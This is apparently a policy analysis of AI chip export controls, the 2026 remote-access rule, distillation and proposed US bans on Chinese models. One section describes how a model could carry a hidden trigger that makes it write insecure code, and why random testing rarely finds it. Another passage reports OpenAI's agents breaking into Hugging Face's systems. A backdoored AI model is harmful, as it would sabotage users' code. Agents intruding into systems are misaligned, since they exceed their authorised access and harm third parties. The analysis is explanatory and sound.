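Estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the need for computing power differ widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. That is a nearly threefold reduction each year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8 to 5.3 times. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability and found somewhat faster progress.

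The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of catastrophic risks from AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, the author fitted a line through the models that set a new low for the computing used to reach it. The median line shows the computing needed falling by a factor of 16 each year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement gives a factor of 60.

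The table applies these rates to a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today, with sixfold as a middle value. The last column shows how many more months a follower lags if its computing power is halved, assuming that leader and follower both quadruple their computing power every year. If the operations needed fall by a factor of *a* each year, the extra lag is 12 × ln 2 / ln(4*a*) months.

| Yearly fall | Operations after one year | Operations after two years | Extra lag from halving a follower's compute |
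|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 months |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 2.0 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 1.5 months |

Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A company limited to training runs of that size would have to wait for the computing requirement to fall before it could reach a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations now. The wait would be about three years at the slowest rate of decline and ten months at the fastest.

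MIRI's estimate is high partly because it includes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason. It also measures matching an existing model, which is easier than building the first one. If a small model learns from a larger one's answers, the estimate includes only the small model's training. Reasoning models improve their scores by computing for longer when they answer, and the estimate leaves out that computing too. Developers may also have tuned recent models to the tests. The author forecast about 20 times for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200, which includes the 2024 estimate.

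The measured lags provide a rough check on the threefold figure. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese rivals combined. If a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power is six months behind, and both quadruple theirs yearly, the computing needed for a given capability must be falling by a factor of about 25 a year. With an eight-month lag, the factor would be about eight. A threefold yearly fall is therefore probably too slow for a follower that copies and distils, although it may be right for one that has to work everything out alone.

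Small developers may gain less than these averages suggest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the source of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Those improvements accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others described in earlier research added less than another tenfold. Combined, that is a gain of less than 100-fold over eleven years, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

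Most of the rest came from methods that work better the more computing power a developer has. The main one was the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. They conclude that, if this pattern holds, algorithmic progress has favoured the companies with the most computing power.

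The largest Transformer in the study had only 29 million parameters, so applying the result to today's models means extrapolating very far. The result is also more relevant to a university laboratory than to Z.ai or Moonshot, which train at a scale where the Transformer's benefits are already large.

### What a limit can achieve

Limiting computing power is a poor way to keep an old capability scarce. The largest released Chinese model took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If the computing needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a training run of that size could achieve what takes 10²⁶ operations today within a year. If it falls threefold a year, that would take about eighteen months. If someone publishes the weights of a suitable model before then, others won't need to train their own.

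Limits on computing power are better suited to preserving a lead, since the company with more chips can use the same new algorithms on a larger scale. But the benefit is modest if followers catch up quickly. At threefold yearly progress, halving a follower's computing power adds more than three months to the lead, but at sixtyfold it adds six weeks.

A shortage of chips can also limit large-scale use. Suppose each chip can run ten copies of a model that searches for software flaws. A country with 100,000 chips can run a million copies at once, while one with 10,000 chips can run 100,000, so the first can search ten times as much software in a day with the same model. Better algorithms let each chip run more copies in both countries, so the ratio stays the same unless one country has better methods.

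Pilz and colleagues expected dangerous capabilities to appear first in the largest developers' models, which would give defenders some time to prepare. They thought this head start would help less in biology, where even a much better model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped design.

### How computing power leaks

Smuggling is the most obvious way around export controls. Mint reported that banned chips worth $1 billion had entered China in a few months of 2025. At $20,000 a chip, the price Amodei used for DeepSeek's purchases, that would be 50,000 chips, or fewer if smugglers charged more. That many chips would be plenty to train another V3 but a small part of what the leading American companies use.

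Chips also leaked to Chinese companies through their foreign subsidiaries. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company with headquarters in China, even if the chips are going to its office in Malaysia. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 moved part of this requirement into its new worldwide licensing system. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing that system four months later, it did not say clearly whether the older requirement still applied.

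A year later, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, said that it did, but allowed genuine data centre operators to keep using chips they already had "until further notice". FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from a Washington research institute that favours tighter controls, called the confusion a loophole and noted that orders to Southeast Asia had surged. The title is overstated, because BIS admitted no failure and maintained that the requirement had applied throughout. FDD also conceded that nobody knew how many chips Chinese companies had bought this way.

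The third leak, probably the largest, was rented computing power. A Chinese company could rent time on Nvidia chips in another country without importing any. For years this looked legal, because BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the user. In January 2025 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds. He also said that Malaysia was building about three gigawatts of data centres, due within a few years, and that much of this capacity was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Three gigawatts was roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, by his account.

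In May 2025, BIS began to discourage suppliers from renting out computing power for Chinese model training. It told them to treat such rentals as a warning sign of possible military or weapons use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The guidance gave suppliers a reason to ask questions but did not ban ordinary commercial training.

### The November 2026 rule

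BIS went much further with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from evading the chip controls through data centres in third countries. It works mainly by controlling the supply of chips to those data centres.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. TPP is the measure of chip power in American export rules. An operator that already has the chips needs a licence to start using them this way. The National Law Review (2026) calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100s, or 334 of the newer B200s, would exceed the limit.

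The supplier has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers computing that a customer uses to train models for Chinese companies, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid it simply by hiring a foreign company to do the training.

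To make smuggling harder, the rule also requires exporters to get licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is a company headquartered in the United States. In the same rule, BIS made it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips manufactured at foreign factories.

The rule leaves several ways to get computing power legally. A Chinese company can rent less than the limit or apply for a licence, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will consider case by case. Data centres can serve Chinese customers without a licence if the computing is used only to recommend products or content. The National Law Review notes that the rule's text does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips there have not been exported. That is an odd gap in a rule about remote access, though American officials can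 more easily monitor data centres at home. In January, BIS had already made it possible to sell H200 chips to China itself.

BIS's legal authority is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over cloud services but did not pass. BIS now says its 2023 rules already required a licence when a Chinese company was to use more than half of a data centre's computing, even remotely. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice. BIS's authority is clearest over chip exports, so a court might uphold that part of the rule but doubt the part that requires existing data centres to get a licence for services they already provide.

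### How much fits under the limit?

DeepSeek trained V3 in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which compute as fast as H100s. On 758 chips, the same training would take

2,788,000 / 758 ≈ 3,680 hours,

or roughly five months. DeepSeek took about two months with its 2,048 chips. A Chinese company could therefore still train a model of V3's size on rented foreign chips without anyone needing a licence, provided that no other Chinese customer was using the same data centre's allowance.

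The limit is much tighter for larger models. At V3's pace, a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations would take about two and a half years, and one of 10²⁶ would take nearly thirteen. With a year of better algorithms, matching the capability of the 10²⁶ run would take about four years if the computing needed falls threefold a year, two years if it falls sixfold, and between 2.5 and 10 months at the two rates in MIRI's analysis. On the fastest estimates, the limit of 12 million TPP would have to be lowered often to keep even large new capabilities out of reach.

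A company might also rent just under the limit in each of ten data centres, which would give it about 7,500 H100s for separate experiments or for serving users. To train one very large model on all of them, it would have to link the sites, and BIS adds together the computing power of linked data centres. The rule therefore restricts a single large training run more than research or everyday use. The company would also have to deal with ten operators, who would know that their customer is Chinese and might prefer to avoid the risk.

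### The first delays

Early reports suggest that Chinese developers are struggling, though most of the details come from unnamed people. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times in late November 2026, says that Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, the roughly 3-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5, that month but did not. Z.ai then hoped to finish it by the end of the year, but one source said the new rule could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

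Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the computing power it uses for training and prefers foreign providers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. At that pace, its next major model would arrive around January 2027, but a source estimated that Kimi K4 might arrive in mid-2027. Moonshot was looking for capacity in Europe, and it had reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

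The longer gap between Moonshot's models is a forecast of what would happen if the company lost all its foreign computing power. It may keep some, since BIS can grant licences and existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain them. People close to the company also had a reason to describe the rule as damaging, because BIS was still taking public comments on it.

### Chips or distillation?

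Meanwhile, American developers were making distillation harder. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation, and it blamed Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, among others. One of Reuters' sources attributed GLM-5.5's delay partly to better safeguards. The November rule can hardly explain why the model missed its original date, because it took effect only on the 19th and gave existing data centres 90 days' grace. Older chip controls may have contributed.

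Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that he expects measures against distillation to matter sooner than limits on rented computing, because developers use other models' answers in post-training, when they improve an existing model between major releases. He expects the limits on computing to matter more for pre-training a new flagship model. By that reasoning, a company short only of chips should be able to keep updating its old models while its new one is delayed, but losing access to Claude's answers should make even updates harder.

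Z.ai's record fits the first pattern better. A few days before the report on GLM-5.5's delay, it released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. But the claim that GLM-5.4 matches models three or four times its size comes from Z.ai itself, so it is hard to tell whether more distillation would have made the update better.

Comparing companies could help separate the effect of rented computing from that of Anthropic's safeguards. Paul Triolo, a partner at a consulting firm, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do. If rented computing is the main factor, those two should slow down more than DeepSeek and Z.ai in 2027. If all the companies that Anthropic accused slow down about equally, its safeguards would be a likelier cause.

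It is also hard to tell how much of the effect each measure caused when both apply. Suppose distilling another model's answers lets a company train a model with a third of the computing power it would otherwise need, and a chip rule halves the computing power it has. If the company loses both the answers and half its chips, it can do only a sixth as much as before. Losing the answers appears to account for four-fifths of that drop if it happens first, but only two-fifths if the chips are lost first.

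According to The Business Times, Moonshot has begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to use. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits its own design changes. Whether or not distillation explains K3's performance, safeguards at one or two companies will do little to prevent the practice if a rival with a nearly equal model leaves its answers unprotected.

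### Can Huawei replace the lost computing?

Moonshot's source said the capacity available in China could not make up for the loss of foreign data centres. Triolo also thinks China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough for training, but he notes that Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips. He called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether such systems can run for long periods at close to Western performance.

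Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but he puts more weight on what happens afterwards. He expects Chinese developers to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions as they adapt to domestic chips. The two analysts differ mainly in emphasis. Chan thinks the real test will be whether a company can train a leading model entirely on Chinese chips. DeepSeek's V4 probably does not pass, since Huawei claimed only a partial role in training the smaller version.

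Critics of the controls had expected faster progress from Chinese chipmakers. *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an August 2025 opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, argued that restrictions push Chinese companies to develop their own chips and then sell them abroad. It claimed Huawei was "quickly filling the gap". Fifteen months later, Moonshot was looking for Nvidia chips in Europe, so Huawei had not filled the gap for one of China's best developers. The piece also cited as evidence Z.ai's GLM-4.5, which ran on only eight Nvidia H20s. That is impressive efficiency for running a model, but it doesn't show how many chips Z.ai needed to train it.

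The broader objection is still serious. Beijing would probably have supported Huawei anyway, but the controls also give Huawei customers who would rather buy from Nvidia. A government that expects the next two or three years to be decisive might accept this drawback, but one that expects the competition to last decades should worry about it more.

### Power and manufacturing

China also has advantages that chip controls do not affect. Mint mentions spare capacity in its electricity grid and its ability to build data centres quickly, while the Hindustan Times piece criticises permitting delays in the United States. Plentiful power can make up for inefficient chips, because a company with cheap electricity can run a Chinese chip that uses twice as much of it for the same work. But the company still needs enough chips to fill its data centres, so China's advantage in power will matter more if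 its supply of chips improves. American companies may have the opposite problem, with more chips than they can connect to the grid.

Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that export controls can gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. It points to drones, batteries and electric vehicles, where Chinese companies lead in production or bring products to market faster. Many uses of AI in such products also have the performance ceiling that Pilz and his co-authors describe. If a small model can already inspect battery cells almost perfectly, a rival with a hundred times the computing power gains almost nothing by training a larger one, and the better manufacturer wins. Chip controls offer more protection in work where extra ability keeps improving results, such as finding software flaws or doing AI research.

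## Should Chinese models be banned inside the United States?

A general ban would be hard to justify. Most of the security worries concern Chinese apps and servers, and an American company can avoid those risks by running the downloaded weights itself. Limits on government use are easier to defend, since agencies hold sensitive data and can use American models instead. By November 2026 the federal government had barred DeepSeek from most of its systems, but private companies could still use Chinese models outside their government work.

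### Who the measures cover

The measures range from blocking one app on civil servants' phones to forbidding Chinese models to everyone in the country.

| Who is affected | Measure | Legal basis | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State employees and contractors | Bans in Texas, New York, Virginia and other states, from early 2025 | Mostly governors' executive powers | In force |
| Federal employees | Blocks by individual agencies, from January 2025 | Each agency's control of its own systems | Largely overtaken by the orders of 2026 |
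| Federal employees | Bills on DeepSeek and "adversarial" AI, 2025 | A new act of Congress | Proposals |
| Intelligence agencies | Defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 | Act of Congress | Law since December 2025 |
| Civilian agencies and their contractors | Homeland Security order against DeepSeek | A 2018 act on supply chains | In force since July 2026 |
| American companies that host or use Chinese models | Security rules, liability or disclosure | Perhaps an executive order | Under discussion |
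| Everyone | Senator Hawley's bill, January 2025 | A new act of Congress | Not law |

States began restricting DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) lists executive action in Texas, New York and Virginia, and bills in Georgia and Kansas that would also have covered other Chinese models. The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* required state employees and contractors to delete DeepSeek's apps from state equipment by 12 February 2025. It also barred anyone from using the apps on the state's wireless networks, apparently even on a personal phone. But the order covers applications that DeepSeek developed, so it seems to leave out another company's app that runs on DeepSeek's weights.

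At first, federal agencies decided for themselves whether to ban DeepSeek. The Defense Information Systems Agency banned it in January 2025, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*, and NASA, the Navy and the Commerce Department took similar steps. The agencies probably lost very little by doing so. The Agriculture Department blocked DeepSeek on 28 January and had recorded one attempt to reach it by late June, according to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened*.

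Some members of Congress wanted a uniform rule. One Senate bill would have given the White House budget office 60 days to write standards for executive agencies to remove DeepSeek's app and any successor from its parent, High-Flyer (summarized in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*). The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would also have created a registry of AI systems from foreign adversaries and a procedure for removing systems from it. Congress passed a narrower measure that year in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which restricted DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

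Hawley's bill would have affected far more people, because it prohibited all imports of Chinese AI. An import ban is poorly suited to files that anyone can copy. American servers already hold the weights of many Chinese models, so unless courts read "import" very broadly, the bill would have done more to keep out new models than old ones. A direct ban on using open models might also violate the First Amendment, as *CNBC* noted in July 2026 when it covered the administration's plans.

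### The order against DeepSeek

The broadest measure now in force requires civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have. It also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed it on 24 July 2026 under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets a council of federal agencies recommend excluding a supplier. His department did not make it public until 19 October.

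The order does not apply to national security systems. The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued separate orders, which Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes as narrower and unexplained. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that American businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek.

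The scope of the phrase about third-party products is unclear. It clearly covers a service that sends an agency's questions to DeepSeek's servers, and probably covers one that runs DeepSeek's weights on a server in Virginia. It might also cover accounting software if the programmers had DeepSeek write some of the code. ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* describes the ban this broadly, as applying to any technology built with the models' aid. Gabrielle Hempel, a strategist at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that the wording "raises some significant questions" about tracing where software comes from.

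Contractors with the relevant clauses in their contracts must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors used DeepSeek in government work, and report anything they find within three business days, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Agencies had 60 days from the order's issuance to request exceptions. If that period began at signature, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before contractors could read the order.

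The order names only DeepSeek, so an agency could comply by switching to Alibaba's Qwen, although Alibaba is also subject to the Chinese laws that Mullin cited. In September, Reuters had reported that a federal website used a model from Alibaba to help people search proposed regulations. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* adds that some of Mullin's other concerns, such as the collection of users' personal data, could apply to American models too.

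### The dispute after Kimi K3

The argument about private use became heated in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had evidence that Moonshot had distilled American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible.

Officials had been discussing restrictions since 2025. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, which relies on reporting by Axios, lists the options:

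- putting Chinese laboratories on a sanctions list;
- issuing security warnings about their models;
- using an executive order to impose security requirements and liability on American companies that host the models.

The Commerce Department reportedly drafted rules in the summer of 2025, but advisers who preferred lighter regulation blocked them. Kimi K3 and personnel changes in the White House later gave supporters of restrictions more influence. One person close to the government described what was happening to Axios as "slower and more durable" than a ban, and mentioned procurement rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure.

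Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, had described how the government could discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. It would "create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off", but not so much that the large cloud companies stopped serving the models, since start-ups would then turn to "sketchier providers". The Decoder presents this as a prediction, though Ball's phrase "a happy middle ground" makes it sound partly like advice. A bank's lawyers, for example, would advise against using Qwen even though no rule forbade it. The bank would have nothing to challenge in court, and officials would never have to show that Qwen was dangerous.

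On 24 July, 32 companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions. It begins with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose successors wrote software that now supports most of the internet. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that depending on a few closed models would create single points of failure. On distillation, they asked for targeted legal remedies and warned against treating a common technique as theft.

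By Microsoft's count, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by September. Many had a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips that run open models, and Microsoft charges customers for access to such models. The signatories' arguments may still be right, but the number of signatures is weak evidence about security.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that David Sacks, by then a former White House AI adviser, was among those accusing the company of lobbying to hamstring its Chinese competitors. Amodei denied this and said he had not signed because he disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

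In his reply, *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "protectionist bans" would not address his most serious concerns. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than America's and use it for military superiority or repression. That risk is the same whether or not an American travel company runs its help desk on Qwen. He also feared that criminals or terrorists would use powerful models in cyberattacks or biological attacks. This is a reason to test models before release, but it has little to do with who their law-abiding users are.

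ANI's *Anthropic says it never sought ban on open-weight AI models* lists three proposals from Amodei: tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. The first two would weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but American customers could still use whatever those competitors released. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* quotes him as saying that distillation cannot give China a lead but can bring it "to within a few months" of the United States. Compulsory tests could still keep some open models off the American market, depending on what the tests required.

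The New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. That would plainly contradict the letter OpenAI had signed, but Anthropic could say it was lobbying only for the measures it supports openly. The Times also reported that the White House preferred bans on particular models to a ban on all of them.

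By November the administration had excluded DeepSeek from government but had taken no other action against the Chinese companies that made the models. Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they used Chinese models. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Two House committee chairmen were also investigating American users of the models, and had written to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

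### Data sent to China

The grounds for a ban depend heavily on how someone uses the model.

| Ground for a ban | Chinese company's own app or API | Weights hosted by an American company | Weights on the user's own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data goes to China | Yes | No, if the host is honest | No, if the network is secure |
| Flaws in the app | Yes | No | No |
| Flaws hidden in the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
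| Censored or slanted answers | Yes | Partly; the host can retrain the model | Partly; the user can retrain it |
| Dependence | Beijing or the developer can cut off service | Only new versions can stop | Only new versions can stop |
| Lost revenue for American laboratories | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The strongest argument in the Homeland Security order concerns data. DeepSeek's own service collects personal details when a user opens an account, and its servers are in China, where the authorities have broad legal powers to obtain companies' data. An official who pasted a draft contract into the app might be giving it to Chinese intelligence.

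None of that happens when the weights run on an American server. The order itself links the collection of account data to "DeepSeek-hosted instances". Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service, told Reuters that it runs its Chinese models only through approved American providers, which keep the data separate. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, said that risks remain even on a company's own infrastructure. He is right if the model can browse the internet or send messages, because a hidden flaw could then cause it to leak what it has read. A company can greatly reduce this risk by blocking the model's connections to outside addresses.

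A badly designed restriction could make data less secure. If large cloud companies stopped hosting Chinese models, some start-ups would use the model developers' own cheap services in China, or an obscure host that passes their data on.

### Flaws and censorship in the weights

The order also warns that DeepSeek's models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Its evidence is research that found several critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Those flaws are a good reason to delete the app, but they are not evidence about the models' weights, which a company can run without installing the app.

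Someone could hide a flaw in the weights by training a model to behave normally until it sees a trigger, such as the name of a particular government agency, and then to write insecure code. The owner could not find this by reading the weights, since they are only numbers. Testing is unreliable too. If the trigger appears in one ordinary prompt in 100,000, the chance that a tester meets it at least once in 10,000 prompts is

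1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)^10,000 ≈ 10%.

The tester would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of hitting the trigger, and would still have to notice that the code was insecure. An attacker could also choose a trigger so rare that random tests would never include it. A clean test result is therefore only modestly reassuring. But a suspicion that no test can settle is a poor basis for a national ban, because it would justify banning any foreign model. Chinese officials have likewise claimed that Anthropic's coding tool contains a backdoor.

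Evaluators have found weak safeguards in Chinese models. GLM-5.2, for example, never refused when CAISI asked it to build exploits. Weak safeguards matter to a company that offers the model to the public, though the company can add its own filters. A ban on American use would do little to stop the attackers who benefit most from weak safeguards, because they can download the weights abroad or ignore the law.

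Censorship is easier to demonstrate than sabotage. A State Department spokesperson told CNBC that Chinese AI is designed to advance Beijing's narratives and censor dissent, and Qwen 2's answer about Taiwan was a clear example. How much harm this does depends on the task, since a slanted model is bad for teaching history but can still sort hotel complaints well. Users can also retrain the model, as the makers of Dolphin did, although they may miss subtler biases.

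### Dependence on Chinese developers

Some officials fear that Beijing is using cheap models to make American companies dependent. Chinese models were the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in October 2026. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* puts their share of the text that OpenRouter processed in mid-2026 at about 61%, and reports that roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, were based on Qwen. OpenRouter's customers compare models and prices, so these figures probably overstate how much the rest of American business relies on China.

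Downloading a model also leaves a company less dependent on its developer than renting access does. A company that rents access can lose it overnight, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June 2026. French president Emmanuel Macron warned at that month's G7 summit that American AI companies would suffer too if Washington could "turn off the switch". Nobody else can switch off a copy of Qwen that a company runs on its own computers. If Beijing used its proposed export licences to stop new releases, the company could keep running its old model while it looked for a replacement.

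A company that uses Chinese models could still face a costly switch later, particularly if it had built many products around one family of them. But a ban would impose that cost immediately, to avoid the chance of Beijing imposing it in future. Helping American developers publish competitive weights would reduce dependence on Chinese models without taking anything away from users. Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI already publish some.

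### Lost revenue and the no-moat premise

American laboratories can lose revenue to a Chinese model however people run it. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, has adopted models from Z.ai and Moonshot, and the start-up Lindy switched to DeepSeek to control its costs. Lost revenue leaves OpenAI and Anthropic with less to spend on chips and research. A supporter of a ban could therefore argue that it would help preserve the American lead.

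How much a ban would bring them depends on how close the Chinese models are. Suppose an American model is worth $1,000 a day to a company and costs $300 a day, while a Chinese model costs only $50 to run. Choosing the Chinese model saves *s* = $250, but it is worth *g* dollars less because it is less capable. A ban then costs the company

max(0, *s* − *g*)

dollars a day.

| Chinese model is worth this much less (*g*) | Company's choice without a ban | Company's daily loss from a ban | American developer's extra revenue |
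|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | Chinese | $200 | $300 |
| $200 | Chinese | $50 | $300 |
| $300 | American | $0 | $0 |

If the no-moat premise is true, a ban brings American developers a lot of money at their customers' expense. If Chinese models are well behind, a ban has almost no effect, good or bad. The security benefits also depend on how many people want to use the models, because a model exposes only its users' data. So a supporter of a ban can't argue both that Chinese models are dangerous because they are popular and that users would lose little because the models are inferior.

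The middle row looks the most favourable to a ban, since the developer gains $300 and the customer loses only $50, but the developer could keep that customer without a ban by cutting its price to just under $250. In the top row, the price would have to fall below $100, which might not cover the developer's costs. The table also assumes that the American price stays at $300 after a ban, even though the developer would then have less reason to keep it down.

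A ban would also take tools from defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face said it had needed a Chinese open model to respond, because closed models restrict cyber security work. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) links this episode to the campaign for open weights. An American ban would not bind the attackers in such a case, or they would not obey it, so the common complaint that a rule burdens only the law-abiding is largely correct here.

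### The case for selective limits

Selective limits depend much less on how fast China catches up. Let *h* be the average daily harm that a user risks by choosing a Chinese model, including harm to other people. A restriction on that user is worthwhile if

*h* > *s* − *g*.

The expected daily harm from using a Chinese model, *h*, is close to zero for a restaurant translating its menu, but a single leak from a tax office could cost more than the office would save in decades. If *h* is $10,000 a day and the office could save at most $250, the restriction makes sense whether the Chinese model is two months or two years behind. The Agriculture Department's single blocked attempt suggests that agencies gave up little.

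The same reasoning favours exceptions, since an agency that runs DeepSeek's weights on an isolated computer faces little risk to its data. Some agencies have good reason to do this. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, has to run Chinese models to evaluate them, so it presumably needs an exception from the Homeland Security order. The order allows exceptions for critical work and the national interest, but does not exempt isolated or locally run models in general.

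Selective limits can also affect users they weren't meant for. Suppose a contractor does 5% of its business with civilian agencies and uses DeepSeek only in the other 95%. It may legally continue, but it has to keep DeepSeek out of its agency work and be able to report any overlap within three days. If that costs more than DeepSeek saves, the contractor will drop the model everywhere. Large companies with government contracts would then avoid Chinese models while start-ups kept using them, much as Ball described.

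A disclosure rule would leave companies free to choose their models, but a notice that says only "we use Chinese AI" would tell customers little. The same notice would apply to a company that sends customers' messages to Hangzhou and to one that runs Qwen on its own computers. Customers worried about privacy would learn more from a notice that said where the model runs and who can read their data, which would be just as useful for an American model.

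A ban on a particular model would be easiest to justify if evaluators found a deliberate flaw in it. Officials would still have to decide whether the ban covers other models built on it. Anysphere, for example, built its Composer 2 coding model by further training a version of Kimi. If Kimi had a hidden flaw, the extra training might not have removed it, and evaluators would have to test Composer 2 separately to find out.

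## If leads are short, is racing for one worthwhile?

Racing for a short lead is usually not worthwhile unless a country could use it to stop others from catching up. Otherwise, the advantage of having the lead and the harm from losing it last only a few months. Anyone who says that a safety rule would lose the race to China therefore needs a reason to think that a short lead can decide the outcome.

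*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a racing government as one that acts mainly to get highly capable AI before anyone else, so it avoids rules that slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals. The usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.

### The symmetry objection

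In June 2025 David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones and warned that the United States might lose its leadership if it adopted strict rules, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*. Two months later he dismissed "doomer narratives" about AI. According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), his main point was that strong competing models were spreading power, so one model was unlikely to dominate.

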